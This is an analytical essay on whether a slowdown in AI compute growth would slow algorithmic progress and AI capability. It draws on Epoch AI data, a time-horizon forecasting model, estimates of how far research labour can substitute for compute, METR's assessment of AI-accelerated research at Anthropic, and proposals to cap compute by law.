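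In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so its effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Growth in training compute then slows to twofold a year, half the previous rate on a logarithmic scale. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Response of algorithms | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year |
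|---|---|---|
| Researchers turn to efficiency | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| No change | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| Slowdown in proportion to compute | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold |

After three years, the laboratory in the first row would have about 24 times as much effective compute as the one in the last.

In the example, tuning existing programs could offset the slowdown for little more than a year. Even perfect software would make the largest training runs only about 2.5 times as fast, and the slowdown leaves the laboratory with half the computing power it would otherwise have had after one year and a quarter after two. After that, only new methods could make up the loss.

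### How fast computing power is growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate has halved, though 2023 was an unusual peak.

It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, the computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

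Leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company can outgrow the total only by taking a larger share of it. If a company started with 10% of the world's AI compute and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need the entire stock within five years.

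Construction and finance could also slow growth. An Epoch AI essay from 2025 argues that investors will prefer to expand compute in steps of about tenfold and check the returns before paying for the next. Each step also takes longer as projects get bigger. Compute grows tenfold a year if a tenfold step takes one year, but only 3.2-fold a year if it takes two years and 2.2-fold if it takes three.

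### A forecast in which algorithms slow down too

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what would happen if algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute. They measured AI capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

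Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. The second describes research:

yearly increase in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E stays constant, this rate falls as A rises, because ideas become harder to find. For the rate to hold steady, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore,

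growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If companies keep the same split of compute between training and experiments, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The time horizon then grows half as fast, provided that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this last condition on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes built with nearly the same methods. With the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This relationship fitted both families fairly well, though it flattened slightly among the largest models.

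One forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend simply continued. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays more distant milestones by longer because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, the remaining progress takes twice as long. A milestone due at the start of 2029 then arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late, in 2036. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it takes longer to reach one month, and the slowdown delays that milestone more.

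When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening among the largest models, the projected delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

The forecast shows how much it would matter if algorithms depend on compute, but it is not evidence that they do, because the second equation assumes this dependence. The test on Llama and Qwen concerns only the first equation. The historical data cannot show whether algorithms depend on compute either, because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, and the ratio between two steady growth rates is constant whether or not one trend causes the other.

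Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour contributes to progress and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45%, almost as much as before. But it counts only human staff, and AI has since become a large source of research labour.

### Time horizons in late 2026

So far, time horizons have grown faster than the old trend, in which they doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models could complete those of up to 27 hours half the time.

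Compute does not seem to have grown fast enough to explain how quickly time horizons are now growing. In the data from 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If that were still true, the compute used for research and training would now have to grow about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grows only fourfold a year and chip sales 2.5-fold. Something else must have lengthened time horizons, such as better methods for training reasoning models, a different choice of tasks or AI's help with research.

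This makes the forecast's dates doubtful but doesn't refute the forecast, because the predicted slowdown has not begun and the formula describes the long run. If a working month has 167 hours, a 27-hour horizon must double 2.6 more times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes until about September 2027, before compute growth slows in OpenAI's projection. In the model, a milestone reached before the slowdown is not delayed, so faster progress now would shift the effects of scarce compute to more difficult tasks.

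That date is a straight extrapolation, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks whose results a computer or a person can check. AI may take longer to reach the same horizon on less well-defined work.

### Swapping researchers for experiments

Whether labour could make up for scarce compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ. If σ is 2, companies raise the ratio of compute to labour by 2% when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

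A standard formula turns σ into a forecast of research output R. With equal weights on research labour L and experimental compute K, it is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. Suppose L, K and R all start at 1, and AI agents then multiply research labour while K stays at 1. The table shows how R changes.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
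|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows correspond to two estimates in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The top row is based on raw compute, and implies that a laboratory whose compute stopped growing could make research almost five times as fast with ten times the labour. The bottom row is based on experiments close in size to a frontier model, and implies that the extra labour would not speed up research.

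The history of language models offers mixed evidence on which estimate is closer to the truth. The optimiser Muon worked in both the nanoGPT speedrun and very large models, which suggests that small experiments can be enough, but Kaplan's rule did not hold at larger scale.

Even a high σ would not make AI labour unlimited, because AI agents also run on chips. A laboratory that is short of chips must choose between running more agents and running more experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the agents' need for chips as a possible bottleneck alongside experimental compute. A slowdown in computing growth would therefore limit the labour that is supposed to replace compute, unless agents needed less compute to run.

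The other reason is that AI may be unable to do some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for the most research that human researchers can do when they have unlimited AI help with a share α of the tasks. Relative to what the same people could do alone, the limit is

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−s)),

where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is less than 1. If s is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is 4. If AI can do 90% of them, it is 100. A few tasks that only people can do may therefore matter little for a while and still set the pace later.

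### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on how far AI labour can speed up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

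The main public measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4.

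*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI's help accounted for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

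If AI did double the pace, it must have much more than doubled research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in two steps. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if only algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour.

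Cotra estimates that the required increase was 4- to 9-fold at the start of the acceleration, a range that allows for uncertainty about METR's figures. Because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, she thinks the increase may have to be about tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. It is encouraging that the two estimates are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

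METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero. In the table above, unlimited labour at most doubles research output when σ is 0.5, which is less than the 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up in Cotra's calculation. Labour therefore seems to have partly replaced experimental compute, if METR is right about the cause and Anthropic's experimental compute followed its earlier trend.

Karthik Tadepalli doubts the second condition in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. METR's finding about training compute is compatible with this objection, since experiments can take a growing share of a company's chips while training runs grow at their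 usual pace.

Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies a company's research labour by 4 and the company also multiplies its experimental compute by 4, progress becomes four times as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would become only 2.1 times as fast. Labour and compute are partial substitutes, because either can speed up research without the other, but each also makes the other more useful. During a slowdown in computing growth, the company could still gain from the extra labour but would lose much of the further gain from matching it with more chips.

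The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour gives labour a weight of 0.67 in research and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. By that formula, if compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep time horizons growing at the same rate. To cancel the slowdown, AI would have to supply the extra growth, a factor of 4.2 every year. A single 12-fold increase in productivity, like the one Anthropic's staff report, would cover less than two years of it.

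AI labour could keep growing at such a rate if each improvement in AI made AI research sufficiently faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out the conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even with human labour and compute held constant. By its tentative calibration, this requires each one-point increase in a capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports, was about 9%, though it was rising.

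That calculation dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic was still adding chips quickly, so METR had little chance to observe the effects of a compute shortage. The assessment is good evidence that AI labour helps while compute is growing, but much weaker evidence that AI labour would be enough if compute stopped growing.

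### How much can researchers discover with eight chips?

In 2025 Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of language models and estimated how much hardware was needed to develop each one. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips. This suggests that researchers could still discover plenty during a slowdown, or even under a strict legal limit on compute.

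Eight H100s are enough to run fairly substantial experiments. At 40% of their peak speed, they perform 10^22 operations in about five weeks. The nanoGPT speedrun also uses eight H100s.

But a count of innovations gives a small adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated came from two changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's rule, and the gains from both grow with compute. Half of the innovations could therefore account for much more or much less than half of the progress, depending on which innovations they were.

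An invention can also take little compute to discover and still need a great deal of compute to be worth much. According to figures quoted by Forethought, the Transformer was about 91 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of the first Transformers. On the same curve, that corresponds to roughly 3 × 10^18 operations, which eight H100s could perform in about 20 minutes. Capping experiments at eight chips would not have prevented the discovery, but capping training runs at eight chips would have kept developers from most of the benefit, which came from using the Transformer at far larger scales.

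Barnett's finding is thus good evidence that small laboratories can keep inventing things, but it does not show that efficiency would keep improving at the historical rate. It also concerns pre-training, and later stages of training may need more compute. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, probably works badly below a certain scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before training has any successes to reinforce. Nobody has measured how the gain from this method changes with compute.

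Forethought argues that scale-dependent gains could imply either slower or faster progress when compute stays constant. The argument for slower progress is that past gains owed much to growing compute, so estimates based on them are too high if compute stops growing.

Algorithms may improve faster than the past suggests if some improvements become useful only on large machines. In that case, researchers who have just reached a new scale may find many improvements that nobody could have noticed before, and could keep improving algorithms for years after their hardware stops growing. A slowdown at 10^27 operations might leave them with more to find than a slowdown at 10^22 would have, though Forethought has no direct evidence of how many such improvements exist.

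This uncertainty matters for proposals to limit compute by law. One proposed international agreement, which Forethought discusses, would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After five years, a run at the cap would match one of 2.4 × 10^26 operations with today's methods. They therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, a step they admit is controversial. If efficiency at a fixed scale improved only half as fast in logarithmic terms, the capped run would match one of 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

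The opposite policy, letting compute grow while slowing algorithmic research, looks harder to carry out. Forethought mentions *AI 2040*, which proposes this policy and would expand training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. If the most valuable algorithmic improvements bring larger gains at larger scale, bigger machines would also make those improvements easier to notice.
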